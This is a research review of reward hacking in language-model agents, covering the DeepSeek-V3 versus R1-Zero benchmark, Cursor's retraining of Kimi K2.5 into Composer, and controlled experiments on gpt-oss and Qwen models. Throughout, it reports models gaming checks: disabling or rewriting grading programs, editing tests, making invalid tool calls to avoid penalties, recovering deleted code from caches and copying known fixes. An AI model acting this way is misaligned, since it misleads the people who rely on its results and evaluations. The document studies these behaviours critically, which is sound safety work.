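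The submission passed the visible check. The grader then recomputed the results on hidden data, and the attempt was recorded under the rules as sequence manipulation. In R1-Zero's reasoning, the decision is described as "prioritizing producing a valid submission given time constraints". Among models that show their reasoning, 72% of exploits came with an explicit justification like this.

These quotations illustrate the kind of behavior the rules detected, but they may not be any model's exact words. The appendix describes them as "synthetic reconstructions" of recurring patterns, although the paper's main text says the appendix contains verbatim excerpts.

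### How solid the numbers are

| | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1-Zero |
|---|---|---|
| Data pipeline | 0.4% | 12.1% |
| Log forensics | 0.8% | 14.0% |
| Performance optimization | 0.7% | 15.8% |
| Multi-file reconstruction | 0.5% | 13.5% |
| **Overall exploit rate** | **0.6%** | **13.9%** |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.1–2.6% | 10.0–18.5% |
| Correct results | 77.8% | 81.2% |

The rates for the separate families don't fit the stated sample size. Each model attempted ten versions of each family, with six steps per version, for a total of 60 observations per family. One exploit in 60 is 1.7%, so a rate of 0.4% is impossible. R1-Zero's rates don't fit either, since 12.1% falls between seven exploits (11.7%) and eight (13.3%). If all four families had the same number of observations, each would need at least 728 to produce V3's four rates.

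The overall confidence intervals suggest a much smaller sample. They match 2 exploits in 275 observations for V3 and 38 in 275 for R1-Zero, and 275 is the sum of 35 chains and the 240 single steps. But two exploits can fall in at most two of the four families, and the table gives V3 a rate above zero in all four. The family rates therefore can't be simple proportions from this sample, and the paper describes no weighting that would explain them. Thaman has promised to release the logs and analysis scripts, which should show where the figures came from.

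Until then, the agreement between the four families adds little evidence, but the overall gap is more convincing. If the true counts are 2 and 38 and the observations are independent, the probability of so large a difference by chance is far below one in a million. Steps from the same task aren't fully independent, so the real uncertainty is larger, but it would have to be much larger for chance to explain the gap.

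V3's true rate could even be zero, because its flagged exploits were mainly leakage, the category in which all three false alarms occurred. R1-Zero's flagged exploits were mainly sequence manipulation and tampering.

### Harder tasks and longer chains

Each step also has a harder version, with two to ten times as much data, more misleading files and tighter limits on time and memory, but the same opportunities to cheat. Successful honest solutions took a median of 23 tool calls, compared with 12 for the standard version. On the harder tasks, V3's exploit rate rose from 0.6% to 3.9% and R1-Zero's from 13.9% to 22.3%. The gap widened from 13.3 to 18.4 percentage points, although V3's rate grew far more in relative terms. V3 could evidently find exploits, and its low rate on standard tasks partly reflects how easy they were to solve honestly.

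All 13 models cheated more on the harder tasks, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, which had no recorded exploits on the standard ones. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) hid a solution file and an exploitable bug in the files around Wordle and two puzzles, then tested five models at five levels of difficulty. Most of those models also cheated more as the games got harder.

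Exploit rates also rose with chain length. They were low for chains of one or two steps, increased moderately up to four, jumped at five and then leveled off. Thaman attributes the jump to the task structure, because the agent can check its own work until the fifth step, which is the first graded on data it can't see.

The chain results don't show that linking tasks together makes a model more likely to cheat at each step. Each model attempted only five chains of each length, so the average exploit rate of 8.1% at length five represents about five exploits across all 13 models. A longer chain also contains more steps at which a model could cheat. If we take each model's overall rate as its chance of cheating at any one step, five independent steps would give an average of about 19%, which is higher than the observed 8.1%.

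### Closing the loopholes

Thaman also ran all the models in a hardened environment with four changes, and measured each change separately. The average exploit rate was 6.5% without the changes. It fell to 3.8% with stricter output checks and protected grading files, to 4.1% with unnecessary files removed from the agent's view, to 4.4% with each step verified, and to 5.2% with intermediate outputs randomized. With all four changes it fell to 0.8%, while the share of correct results barely changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%.

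The 6.5% baseline is hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper. The 13 models' exploit rates on standard tasks average 4.6%, although their success rates do average about 83%. The baseline may include harder tasks, whose exploit rates average 9.2%, but the paper doesn't specify the mix of tasks.

The hardened results also combine all the models, so they don't show how much of the gap between V3 and R1-Zero remained. They do show that the same trained model can cheat often or almost never depending on which files it can reach, so an exploit rate describes a model in a particular environment.

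### What DeepSeek did after pretraining

Thaman describes V3's training as "SFT-focused" and R1-Zero's as reinforcement learning from the base model. The difference is less clear-cut in DeepSeek's own reports.

According to *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), V3 first went through supervised fine-tuning on 1.5 million examples. For the reasoning examples, DeepSeek used an internal version of R1, whose answers were accurate but too long and badly formatted. It then used supervised and reinforcement learning to train specialist models, in areas such as math and code, that kept R1's habits of checking and reflection but wrote more concisely. Good answers from these specialists went into V3's fine-tuning data, so V3 learned much of its reasoning by imitating models trained with reinforcement learning.

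DeepSeek then gave V3 its own reinforcement learning, using GRPO, the same algorithm as for R1-Zero. The tasks included coding, math, writing, role-playing and question answering. DeepSeek scored answers with rules where rules could check them, for instance by running code against test cases, and otherwise with a reward model, a network trained to judge answers.

*DeepSeek-R1* reports that R1-Zero, which skipped the supervised stage, trained for 10,400 steps. Each step included 16 attempts at each of 32 questions, for a total of about 5.3 million rollouts. The reward gave equal weight to reaching a correct result and to putting the reasoning between the required markers.

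| | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1-Zero |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised examples | 1.5 million | none |
| Reinforcement-learning tasks | reasoning and general conversation | reasoning only |
| Grader | rules and a reward model | rules only |
| IFEval score (following instructions) | 86.1% | 46.6% |

Both models were trained with rewards for correct answers, including code that passes tests, so the comparison isn't between a model with reinforcement learning and one without it. The models differ in how much of their training used such rewards and in everything else V3 learned alongside them.

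DeepSeek chose rule-based grading for R1-Zero partly to prevent reward hacking. It had found that models learn to exploit neural reward models during long training, and the V3 report describes rule-based grading as resistant to manipulation. DeepSeek later saw reward hacking when it trained R1 with a reward model for helpfulness. The reward kept rising while performance on programming contests fell. It therefore limited preference-based rewards to the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final stage.

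As DeepSeek describes the training, R1-Zero answered questions in text and had no tools, so it could not read or edit a grading script. Its high exploit rate in Thaman's test therefore doesn't mean that these precautions failed during training. If reinforcement learning caused the exploits, it must have done so indirectly, perhaps by strengthening a general tendency to do whatever passes a check.

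### What R1-Zero never learned

Another explanation is that R1-Zero lacks training that would have discouraged cheating. V3 was trained to imitate many carefully selected answers, including general-conversation answers that human annotators had verified. R1-Zero's training included no examples of a helpful assistant and no reward for helpfulness or safety. A base model's training text describes both honest work and cheating, and rewarding only correct answers does little to favor either when both pass the check.

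R1-Zero's low score for following instructions makes this more plausible. Carelessness can also trigger some of the benchmark's rules. For example, writing any file into the task folder counts as attempted tampering, and producing a late result without the required earlier files can count as sequence manipulation. A model that often ignores instructions could do either without trying to fool a grader. Thaman manually reviewed 50 flagged attempts and found no such cases, but the sample was drawn from all the models together, so it is weak evidence about R1-Zero.

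R1-Zero's success in the benchmark is also surprising given its low score on Aider-Polyglot, a coding test that requires edits in a fixed format. It got 81.2% of the benchmark's tasks right, more than V3, but *DeepSeek-R1* reports that it scored only 12.2% on Aider-Polyglot, compared with 49.6% for V3. The benchmark's tool format may suit R1-Zero better, but a model that does this poorly with formatting would ordinarily have trouble with long sequences of tool calls.

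Testing the full DeepSeek-R1 could separate the two explanations, because its recipe added the chat and safety training that R1-Zero lacked. R1 scores 83.3% on following instructions, close to V3. If R1 cheated as rarely as V3, that training would appear to make the difference, but if it cheated about as often as R1-Zero, the missing training would be a poor explanation for R1-Zero's higher rate.

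R1 isn't among the 13 models, but Thaman cites a report from Palisade Research, an AI safety group, in which R1 tried to get around the rules when playing chess as an agent. The extra training evidently didn't eliminate such behavior. The report can't show how much the training helped, because it used a different test and has no figures for V3 or R1-Zero.

DeepSeek-V3-Base is missing as well, so it is unclear whether reinforcement learning raised the exploit rate at all. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) describes two competing accounts. One is that models inherit their hacking from the base model and reinforcement learning adds little. The other is that reinforcement learning amplifies it. Both fit the DeepSeek result, since R1-Zero may have kept a tendency that V3's training suppressed, or acquired one that V3 never had. Testing the base model directly would be difficult because base models make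 poor agents, but testing early checkpoints of R1-Zero could show whether the rate rose during training.

Thaman calls the comparison observational and describes the result as an association between cheating and training dominated by reinforcement learning. The figures support that association well for this pair of models, but they don't show how much of the 13-point gap came from the rewards R1-Zero received and how much from the training it missed.

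### Other developers and later siblings

As further support, Thaman compares models from the same developer. OpenAI's GPT-4o had an exploit rate of 0.9%, while its reasoning models ranged from 6.8% for o1 to 11.8% for o3. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash had a rate of 0.8%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro 4.6%. But neither company publishes enough to establish that its models share a base, and the models also differ in capability.

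Anthropic's models fit the pattern less well. Thaman counts Claude 3.7 Sonnet (3.9%) as closer to a reasoning model than Claude Sonnet 4.5 (0%), although 4.5 is newer. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) tested coding agents that could edit their own test files and found that cheating declined across successive Anthropic reasoning models. They note that the newer models may need harder problems before they cheat. Either way, we can't infer a model's exploit rate from whether it is a reasoning model.

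Models from the OLMo 3 family, whose developer publishes checkpoints from several stages of training, offer a cleaner comparison. Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, gave models descriptions of trains, some heading east and some west, and asked for a logical rule that explains the direction. A simple checker also accepts a list of the eastbound trains, which doesn't explain their direction. To detect such lists, the researchers renamed the trains and checked the answer again. A real rule, such as "trains with a red car go east", still works after the renaming, but a list fails.

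OLMo-3 32B took no shortcuts in 1,000 tasks. OLMo-3.1 32B, which had the same training setup but longer reinforcement learning, took 13. If both models had the same underlying rate, the probability that all 13 would come from the same model is about 1 in 4,000. Missing chat or safety training can't easily explain the difference, because the shorter-trained model went through the same earlier stages. This comparison is therefore better evidence than the DeepSeek pair that more reinforcement learning can itself increase hacking. But the effect is small, at 1.3% of tasks, and the models were giving single answers to logic puzzles rather than working as agents.

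In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) compared three pairs of OLMo 3 checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning. The training included requests with conditions that a program can check, such as using exactly five numbers. In every pair, the later checkpoint met more of the conditions but answered the underlying request less well, according to language-model judges. The starting checkpoints had already gone through preference training, so skipping that stage again can't explain the decline. But the reinforcement learning also covered other tasks, so the condition-checking grader may not be the only cause.

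Thaman suggests testing the open-weight Qwen3 siblings next, and their results may differ from the DeepSeek pair's. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports that it was unexpectedly hard to get models to hack through reinforcement learning on about 750 coding problems. EleutherAI suspects that Qwen3 models tend not to carry hacking over from one problem to another. In EleutherAI's supervised experiments, OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS models carried it over much more readily. If that difference holds for agents, a recipe that produced widespread cheating in one base model could cause almost none in another.

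## What Cursor reported after retraining Kimi K2.5

The people who train a model can sometimes report when a behavior appeared during training and which reward came before it. A benchmark like Thaman's can't show either, because it tests finished models. Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in AI agents, has described how it turned Moonshot's open-weight model Kimi K2.5 into two coding agents, Composer 2 (March 2026) and Composer 2.5 (May 2026). It names several unwanted behaviors that appeared during training and describes what it changed in response. It rarely says how often a behavior occurred or gives results from a comparison run without the change.

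### Two recipes for one model

Moonshot trained K2.5 as a general assistant that can also interpret images and act as an agent. According to *Kimi K2.5* (2026), Moonshot started from a late checkpoint of an earlier model, Kimi K2, and continued pretraining on about 15 trillion tokens of text and images before the supervised and reinforcement-learning stages. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how Cursor then retrained K2.5.

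| Part | Moonshot's K2.5 | Cursor's Composer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Extra pretraining | text and images, on top of Kimi K2 | mostly code, on top of K2.5 |
| Supervised stage | answers from K2, K2 Thinking and in-house expert models | a short stage on targeted coding tasks |
| Reinforcement-learning tasks | reasoning, coding, search, vision and general requests | software engineering in simulated Cursor sessions |
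| Main reward | rules where an answer can be checked, plus models that judge quality | correct, succinct code that follows good engineering practice |
| Additional rewards | a token budget; bonuses for dividing work among subagents | style, communication and tool use; a length penalty |

During reinforcement learning, Cursor gave the model the same tools its customers' agents use, for reading and editing files, running shell commands, and searching the codebase and the web. Rollouts can outgrow the model's context window, so it learns to summarize its progress and continue from the summary. The final reward applies to every token in the rollout, including the summaries. Training on these long rollouts favors persistence, as does Cursor's selection of harder tasks in later stages, based partly on how many turns and thinking tokens earlier rollouts had needed.

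Moonshot released only the post-trained checkpoint of K2.5, so Cursor apparently built Composer 2 on a model that had already been through all of Moonshot's training, not on a base model the two share. Cursor then did a great deal of further training. Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent testing firm, reports that Cursor attributes about 85% of Composer 2.5's total compute to its own additional training. That figure doesn't separate pretraining from reinforcement learning.

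The extra pretraining matters for the comparison because it affects what reinforcement learning achieves. In a smaller experiment, Cursor gave Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B three different amounts of code pretraining, followed by the same short supervised stage and the same reinforcement learning. The checkpoints that predicted code better earned higher rewards. This is one of the few controlled comparisons Cursor describes, but it measured only reward, not whether the extra code also made the agents more persistent or more likely to cheat.

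Moonshot released its own successor to K2.5, Kimi K2.6, in April 2026. It has the same architecture and looks more like a sibling, but Moonshot hasn't disclosed its training data or methods, so its recipe can't be compared with the other two.

The published scores also depend on the harness:

| Test | K2.5 in Cursor's harness | K2.5, Moonshot's figure | Composer 2 in Cursor's harness | K2.6, Moonshot's figure |
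|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 65.1 | 73.0 | 73.7 | 76.7 |
| Terminal-Bench | 47.3 | 50.8 | 61.7 | 66.7 |
| CursorBench | 36.0 | — | 61.3 | — |

On SWE-bench Multilingual, which consists of real bugs in several programming languages, Composer 2 beat K2.5 by 8.6 points in Cursor's harness, but by only 0.7 points if we use Moonshot's score for K2.5. Unlike K2.5, Composer 2 had trained in Cursor's harness, so much of the gain may come from familiarity with the tools. The gains on Terminal-Bench are large whichever K2.5 score we use. CursorBench, where the gap is widest, comes from Cursor engineers' coding sessions.

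Cursor also found that Composer 2's average score and its best score over several attempts rose together. In *A technical report on Composer 2*, Rush takes this as a sign that the model was learning new solution paths. It could equally mean that the model became more likely to produce solutions it could already find, but too rarely for them to appear in a few attempts.

### Behaviors that appeared during training

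In addition to the main reward, Cursor rewarded good coding style and communication, and penalized the model for using tools poorly, such as creating a to-do list and leaving items unfinished. Cursor watched the model during training and occasionally added further rewards when something went wrong. For example, the model began to write long chains of reasoning in code comments, and it sometimes stopped using any tool except the terminal.

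Cursor doesn't explain either behavior. The use of the terminal is easier to understand, since shell commands can read, edit and search files, and a reward for working code does little to encourage use of the dedicated tools. The comments may have been a way around the length penalty. Cursor weights thinking tokens and tool-call tokens separately, and a comment written through the editing tool presumably counts as part of a tool call. If thinking tokens were penalized more heavily, moving the reasoning into comments would have reduced the penalty. But Cursor hasn't published those weightings, and reasoning next to the code may simply have helped.

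Small extra rewards can also have a disproportionate effect, because GRPO divides advantages by the standard deviation of the rewards, which cancels their scale. If four rollouts all solve a task and one earns 0.01 more for style, that rollout gets the same advantage (+1.73) as it would if it were the only one to succeed. Cursor therefore left out the division (along with GRPO's length normalization). Without it, the rollout with the style bonus gets an advantage of +0.0075 and the others get −0.0025, so a task where correctness differs has far more influence on the update.

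In a post about training Composer on live use, Cursor describes two clearer cases of reward hacking. In the first, Cursor discarded rollouts that contained an invalid tool call, and Composer learned to make invalid calls on purpose when it was likely to fail, which let it avoid the negative reward. A discarded rollout doesn't directly update the model, but the share of invalid calls can still grow because training makes ordinary failures less likely and doesn't penalize invalid calls. Cursor fixed the problem by counting invalid calls as failures.

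In the other case, the reward depended partly on the edits the model made. Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of attempting risky edits, because it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. A reader who didn't know the reward formula would find it hard to recognize a transcript full of sensible-looking questions as a hack.

Moonshot describes a similar problem in K2.5's agent swarm, in which one model, the orchestrator, divides a task among subagents. An orchestrator rewarded only for the outcome can end up doing everything itself, so Moonshot added a bonus for creating subagents. The orchestrator can then earn reward by creating many subagents without dividing the work usefully, a hack Moonshot calls "spurious parallelism". To prevent this, Moonshot added a second bonus for subtasks that subagents finish. An orchestrator could still earn both bonuses by assigning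 trivial subtasks, but Moonshot reduced the bonuses to zero over the course of training, so that by the end it rewarded only the outcome.

*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) treats Moonshot's account as a company report because it discloses the parts of the reward but too little about the optimizer, data and ablations to reproduce the training. The same caution applies to most of Cursor's examples. The broken tool calls are the most convincing because the loophole explains why the behavior would lead to a higher reward. We know only that the behaviors involving comments and the terminal appeared under a certain mix of rewards.

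### How the length penalty works

Cursor wanted quick answers to easy requests without cutting off work on hard ones. It subtracts a cost from each rollout's reward:

C(x) = ((1 + kx)^(1−q) − 1) / (k(1 − q))

Here x is a weighted combination of thinking, tool-call, tool-output and final-message tokens, plus the number of tool calls and turns. The penalty therefore discourages persistence as well as verbosity. The constants k and q set the curvature. With q = 0, the formula reduces to the linear penalty C(x) = x.

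Cursor hasn't published its values for k and q, but k = 1 and q = 0.5 are easy to work with. The formula becomes 2(√(1 + x) − 1), so a rollout with x = 3 gets a penalty of 2(2 − 1) = 2, and one with x = 99 gets a penalty of 2(10 − 1) = 18. The second rollout is 33 times as long, but its penalty is only nine times as large. A linear penalty that was also 2 at x = 3 would be 66 at x = 99.

The model's choices depend on how much a little more work adds to the penalty. Going from x = 3 to x = 6 adds about 1.29, while going from 99 to 102 adds about 0.30. If a correct solution were worth 10 points, three more units of work would be worthwhile on the short rollout only if they raised the chance of success by about 13 percentage points. On the long rollout, an increase of about 3 percentage points would be enough.

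The formula does not measure difficulty. On an easy task, most rollouts succeed and their rewards differ mainly in the length penalty, so training favors the shortest. On a hard task, some rollouts fail, and the reward for success can easily outweigh the small penalty for continuing. The penalty for each additional step is also lower on an easy task that requires many steps, so the model has less incentive to use fewer steps there.

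Cursor credits such penalties with efficient behaviors like making several tool calls in parallel. This fits the formula, because parallel calls reduce the number of turns even if the number of calls stays the same. But Cursor reports no matching run without the penalty, so the size of the effect is unknown.

Moonshot approached the same problem with Toggle, a method that alternates between two reward rules. In one phase, if the model already solves a problem often enough, a correct answer earns its reward only if it stays within a token budget. Suppose the threshold for "often enough" is half of the rollouts. If 12 of 16 rollouts succeed, a correct answer that exceeds the budget earns nothing. If only 4 succeed, a correct answer earns its full reward at any length up to the general maximum. In the other phase, the budget doesn't apply. Moonshot sets each problem's budget at the start, based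 on the lengths of the model's own correct answers.

Moonshot alternates the phases because models trained under rigid budgets had failed to use extra tokens later and cut their reasoning short even on complex problems. It tested Toggle on K2 Thinking, an earlier reasoning model, and found that output tokens fell by 25–30% with almost no loss of performance. Repeated checks and mechanical calculations became much rarer. Training only on math and programming also shortened answers on science and general-knowledge tests. Moonshot doesn't describe a control run with the same amount of training and no budget, but a drop this large at nearly constant accuracy is fairly good evidence that the budget worked.

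K2.5 itself generated fewer tokens than K2 Thinking on six of seven reasoning tests (for example, 25,000 instead of 30,000 on AIME 2025) and scored higher on all seven. The two models also differ in pretraining, so these improvements can't all be attributed to the budget.

### Composer 2.5 and the harder tasks

Cursor trained Composer 2.5 from the same K2.5 checkpoint as Composer 2, with broadly the same recipe. *Introducing Composer 2.5* explains that the model had begun to solve most of its training problems during reinforcement learning, and that it learns little from problems it always solves. Cursor therefore generated harder problems and used 25 times as many synthetic tasks as it had for Composer 2.

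One way to make such a task is to delete a feature. An agent receives a codebase with a large set of tests and removes the code for one feature while keeping the rest functional. The model in training then has to rebuild the feature, and the feature's tests serve as the grader. This produces realistic tasks with little effort, but traces of the deleted code can remain in the codebase.

Composer 2.5 found some workarounds during training. In one task, it located a leftover cache from a Python type checker, worked out the file format and recovered the signature of a deleted function. In another, it decompiled Java bytecode to reconstruct a third-party API. Cursor discovered both with agents that monitor training. The first is a fairly clear workaround, since the cache was an unintended byproduct of how Cursor built the task. The second is more debatable, because a human programmer without documentation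 might also decompile a library.

Cursor attributes these cases to creating synthetic tasks on a large scale. That is plausible, since more generated tasks mean more leftovers to find. But Cursor also says the workarounds became more sophisticated as the model became more capable, and it doesn't report how often either Composer model used them. The examples show that the loopholes existed and that the model used them, but they don't show that a 25-fold increase in tasks caused more cheating per task.

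### Correcting a single turn

Rewarding a whole rollout is a poor way to correct one small mistake. If an agent calls a tool that doesn't exist, gets the error "Tool not found", and then solves the task with hundreds of valid calls, the final reward will be high, so training can reinforce the bad call along with everything else.

For Composer 2.5, Cursor added a method it calls targeted textual feedback. For example, if the model calls an unavailable tool, the training program goes back to that turn and inserts a hint into the context listing the available tools. With the hint, the model assigns a lower probability to the unavailable tool and a higher one to a valid replacement. Cursor then adjusts the model's parameters so that its probabilities without the hint move closer to those with it, for that turn only. The model still trains on the ordinary reward for the rest of the rollout.

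Cursor applied the method to coding style and communication as well as tool errors, but did not report before-and-after error rates. Because the method trains the model to imitate a better-informed version of itself, a difference in style between Composer 2.5 and Composer 2 may have nothing to do with how Cursor rewarded the rollouts.

### Measurements of the finished models

Cursor later audited its own model for cheating. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain tested agents on bugs from public code repositories. The fixes for such bugs are often available online or in the repository's later history. He ran the tests in Cursor's standard harness and in a strict one that removed the history and blocked most internet access.

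| Model | SWE-bench Pro, loss in strict harness | SWE-bench Multilingual, loss in strict harness |
|---|---|---|
| Composer 2.5 | 20.7 points (74.7% to 54.0%) | 7.5 points |
| Claude Opus 4.8 Max | 14.1 points (87.1% to 73.0%) | 9.1 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | under 1 point | under 1 point |

Composer 2.5's drop in score on SWE-bench Pro was the largest in the study. In one run, the model found the commit that fixed the bug and applied it directly. Cursor had little reason to exaggerate this result, because it discredits a high score for Cursor's own model.

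The loss in points doesn't measure how often a model cheated, because a model that looked up a fix might have solved the bug without it, and blocking the internet can also hinder legitimate research. For Opus 4.8 Max, Jain used another model to review the transcripts, and it classified 63% of the successful solutions on SWE-bench Pro as having retrieved the fix. He gives no such figure for Composer. He also found that attempts to hack increased when models were prompted to keep working without stopping, so the loss in points depends partly on the instructions.

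Composer's training might have encouraged these lookups. Copying a known fix usually takes fewer steps than working one out, so a length penalty would favor copying wherever the environment allowed it. Nobody has tested this, and Jain's results don't include a Kimi model, so the habit could also have come from K2.5.

K2.5 exploits some loopholes even without Cursor's retraining. Roth and colleagues tested it on a larger version of their benchmark, with 21 text games and four kinds of planted exploit. K2.5 used an exploit in 19.0% of trajectories on average, close to the 17.2% average for all 12 models.

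| Planted exploit | K2.5's hack rate |
|---|---|
| Bug in the game's code | 40% |
| Reading the opponent's prompt | 31.4% |
| Editing the opponent's prompt | 2.9% |
| Hidden solution file | 1.8% |

The hidden-solution exploit most resembles looking up a fix, so if its low rate carried over to coding, Cursor's training would be a likelier cause of Composer 2.5's lookups. But the rates vary so much between exploits that a result from text games is a weak guide to software engineering, and Roth and colleagues didn't test Composer.

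Independent figures for length and persistence are even scarcer. Artificial Analysis counted about 160 million reasoning tokens for K2.6 on its full set of tests, compared with about 190 million for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 110 million for GPT-5.4. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Artificial Analysis measured an average of 6.7 minutes per coding task for Composer 2.5. That time depends on server speed as well as the number of tokens and turns, so it can't be compared with K2.6's token count.

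On its Kimi site, Moonshot describes K2.6 working on one programming project for more than 12 hours and 4,000 tool calls. Moonshot also raised the limits for a swarm from 100 subagents and 1,500 steps to 300 subagents and 4,000 steps. A selected demonstration and product limits don't show how long K2.6 typically works before it stops.

Outsiders can download K2.5 but can use Composer only through Cursor's products, so it is difficult for them to compare the models in a neutral harness. Cursor could make the comparison more easily, since it has already run K2.5 in its harness. Testing K2.5, Composer 2 and Composer 2.5 with and without access to the known fixes would show whether looking up those fixes became more common with Cursor's training, but not which part of the training was responsible.

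## Controlled experiments on reward hacking

Outside researchers can't remove the leftover files that Composer exploited and retrain it, but they can run a similar test on smaller open-weight models. They start several training runs from the same checkpoint, leave a loophole in some of them, and compare how often the resulting models cheat.

### Hackable tasks against ordinary ones

Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, ran this test on gpt-oss-20b, the smaller of OpenAI's two open-weight reasoning models. They first trained the model to follow a written constitution with five rules: avoid harm, be honest, never game an evaluation, favor America, and prefer six particular cheeses. The original model has neither of the last two preferences, so they show how well the training worked. Training used synthetic documents, then example answers, and finally reinforcement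 learning in which another model judged whether each answer followed the constitution.

The "assigned rules" version of the model learned that its rules are binding because the constitution assigns them. The "value-grounded" version learned the same rules, but with the reason that following them serves America. According to its constitution, for example, the model should avoid harm because America's lead in AI depends on the world trusting American AI.

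Khursheed and colleagues then trained each version in two ways, for 50 steps each. One used deliberately exploitable coding tasks from Yudelson and Ivanov's *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, which, for instance, let the model edit some of the test cases. The other used SWE-smith, a set of ordinary bug-fixing tasks, where the training program restored the original tests before grading, so the model gained nothing by editing them.

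To measure hacking afterwards, they used programming problems whose tests contradict the instructions. No correct program can pass such tests, so every pass is a hack. The prompt tells the model to stop and point out the contradiction.

| Version | Hack rate after ordinary coding tasks | Hack rate after hackable tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned rules | 0.5% | 52% |
| Value-grounded rules | 6.4% | 13% |

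The benchmark has 204 usable problems, so the rates after ordinary training correspond to 1 and 13 hacks. The hack rate of the original gpt-oss-20b, without character training, rose from 3% to 38% after training on the hackable tasks.

Repeated runs of the same recipe varied so much that the gap between the two versions in the table is within the noise. Khursheed and colleagues therefore don't conclude that giving a model reasons for its rules protects it. Chance could easily cause this much variation, since a run can't reinforce an exploit until some rollout happens to find it. The researchers ran the hackable training three times per version and discarded one assigned-rules run in which the model's reasoning had broken down, so the 52% is an average of only two runs. They also did the character training only once for each version.

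The comparison between the two kinds of training is also weakened by differences in the tasks, not just the loopholes. SWE-smith consists of repairs to existing software, while the hackable set also includes self-contained programming problems, which are closer to the test, so some of the difference may come from practice on similar problems. Ordinary training wasn't entirely harmless either. On School of Reward Hacks, a set of mostly written tasks whose prompts state a gameable score (such as a thank-you note graded by how many grateful phrases it contains), the assigned-rules version rose from 23% to 30%.

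Rewarding good behavior alongside the hackable tasks reduced hacking on written tasks but had no detectable effect on code. Khursheed and colleagues devoted about a quarter of each step's tokens to questions about the constitution, including some about its rule against gaming metrics, and the models hacked the impossible coding problems as much as before. On the written tasks in School of Reward Hacks, the two versions hacked in 26% and 24% of cases, compared with 37% for both when ordinary chat replaced the constitution questions.

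In a second experiment, the grader directly rewarded the forbidden behavior of answering harmful requests, but only when the request was phrased as a math problem. The original model's rate of harmful answers to such requests rose from 8% to 82% in 60 steps, while the character-trained versions averaged 60%. After 120 steps, the original model had reached 92% and the character-trained versions 85–91%. Character training only delayed the change, and the delay was about as long for a version trained without the rule against harm.

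The versions with a constitution also justified their harmful answers more often. The reasoning for 92% of these answers included an argument that the rules didn't apply to the request, compared with 34% for the original model. The paper's title comes from a case in which the model's reasoning included the claim that a homemade blade was "just a small weapon".

### A few cheating examples

Supervised training can make some models more prone to cheating than others before anyone gives them a hackable task. Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Countdown-Code* with an arithmetic puzzle in which the model must combine a set of numbers, using each once, to reach a target. For example, it can reach 22 from 3, 5 and 7 with 3 × 5 + 7.

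The model receives the puzzle in one file and the program that checks the answer in another, and it can rewrite both. During training, it earns a reward whenever the checking program reports success. The researchers separately test its answer against the original puzzle. A rollout that passes the first check and fails the second is a hack, so they can count hacks exactly, without a judge.

The researchers prepared the models with solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini, keeping the 15,599 that passed the checking program. O4-mini sometimes cheated when it couldn't find a solution, so about 1.2% of the examples they kept (roughly 190) were hacks that nobody had planted. Keeping only solutions that pass is a common way to clean such data, but it can't remove hacks that were written to pass.

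Reinforcement learning alone made only two of eight models hack. One of them, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, ended up cheating on about 60% of puzzles. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct didn't learn to cheat from reinforcement learning alone, and it almost never cheated after the supervised stage alone. But when reinforcement learning followed the supervised stage, its hack rate reached 96%, or 85% when its outputs were sampled more randomly.

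Neither supervised training nor GRPO alone was enough to make the 7B model hack its reward, probably because GRPO can amplify only hacks that appear in some rollout, and the supervised examples led the model to produce a few.

The examples also affected how the models cheated. The 7B model nearly always disabled the check, as o4-mini had done in some of the examples. The 3B model, which hadn't seen the examples, changed the target to a number its own expression could reach.

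In the most informative comparison, Khalifa and colleagues removed the cheating examples, about 1% of the supervised data, and changed nothing else. The 7B model went through the same reinforcement learning and could still edit the checking program, but its hack rate stayed near zero. The model solved about 78% of the puzzles honestly, more than under any other countermeasure they tried. For this model, an editable checking program led to widespread cheating only when the supervised data included examples of how to cheat.

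Among the other models, Llama-3.1-8B hardly cheated even after the supervised stage. Llama-3.2-3B's cheating rate stayed below 20% with the original examples but reached about 80% after training on 2,000 examples, 5% of which were hacks. Those 100 hacks were fewer than in the original set, so the share of hacks seems to matter more than the number. But the smaller set also had far fewer honest solutions, which may have left the model worse at solving puzzles and so with more to gain from cheating.

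Khalifa and colleagues then tested whether the behavior carried over to HumanEval, a standard set of short programming problems. They showed the models up to three tests per problem and hid the rest. They used another model to flag solutions that simply returned the expected values from the visible tests.

| Model | Before training | After supervised examples and reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
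| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 4% | 41% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 3% | 38% |

These percentages are out of the solutions that passed the visible tests. Agreement between the flagging model and human reviewers was only moderate to substantial, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the increases are large. In a third model, Qwen3-8B, the rate was 3% after the supervised stage and 17% after reinforcement learning, so most of the increase came from the second stage.

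A further experiment by Khalifa and colleagues suggests that learning to cheat on the puzzles increased later hacking, beyond any effect of narrow training, which might itself make a model worse at programming and more inclined to take shortcuts. When they reduced the reward for hacks during the puzzle training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's hacking rate on HumanEval fell from 38% to 15% with the largest penalty, still well above the 3% it started with.

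### The same tasks with and without an editable grader

The most direct way to measure the effect of a loophole is to keep the tasks the same and change only whether the model can tamper with the grader. Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, did this with LeetCode programming problems. A program earned 0.5 points if it compiled and 3 more if it passed every test. In half the setups, the model could also replace the function that ran the tests, although the prompt never suggested it. Wu and Tang then gave every model the chance to tamper and counted how often it did.

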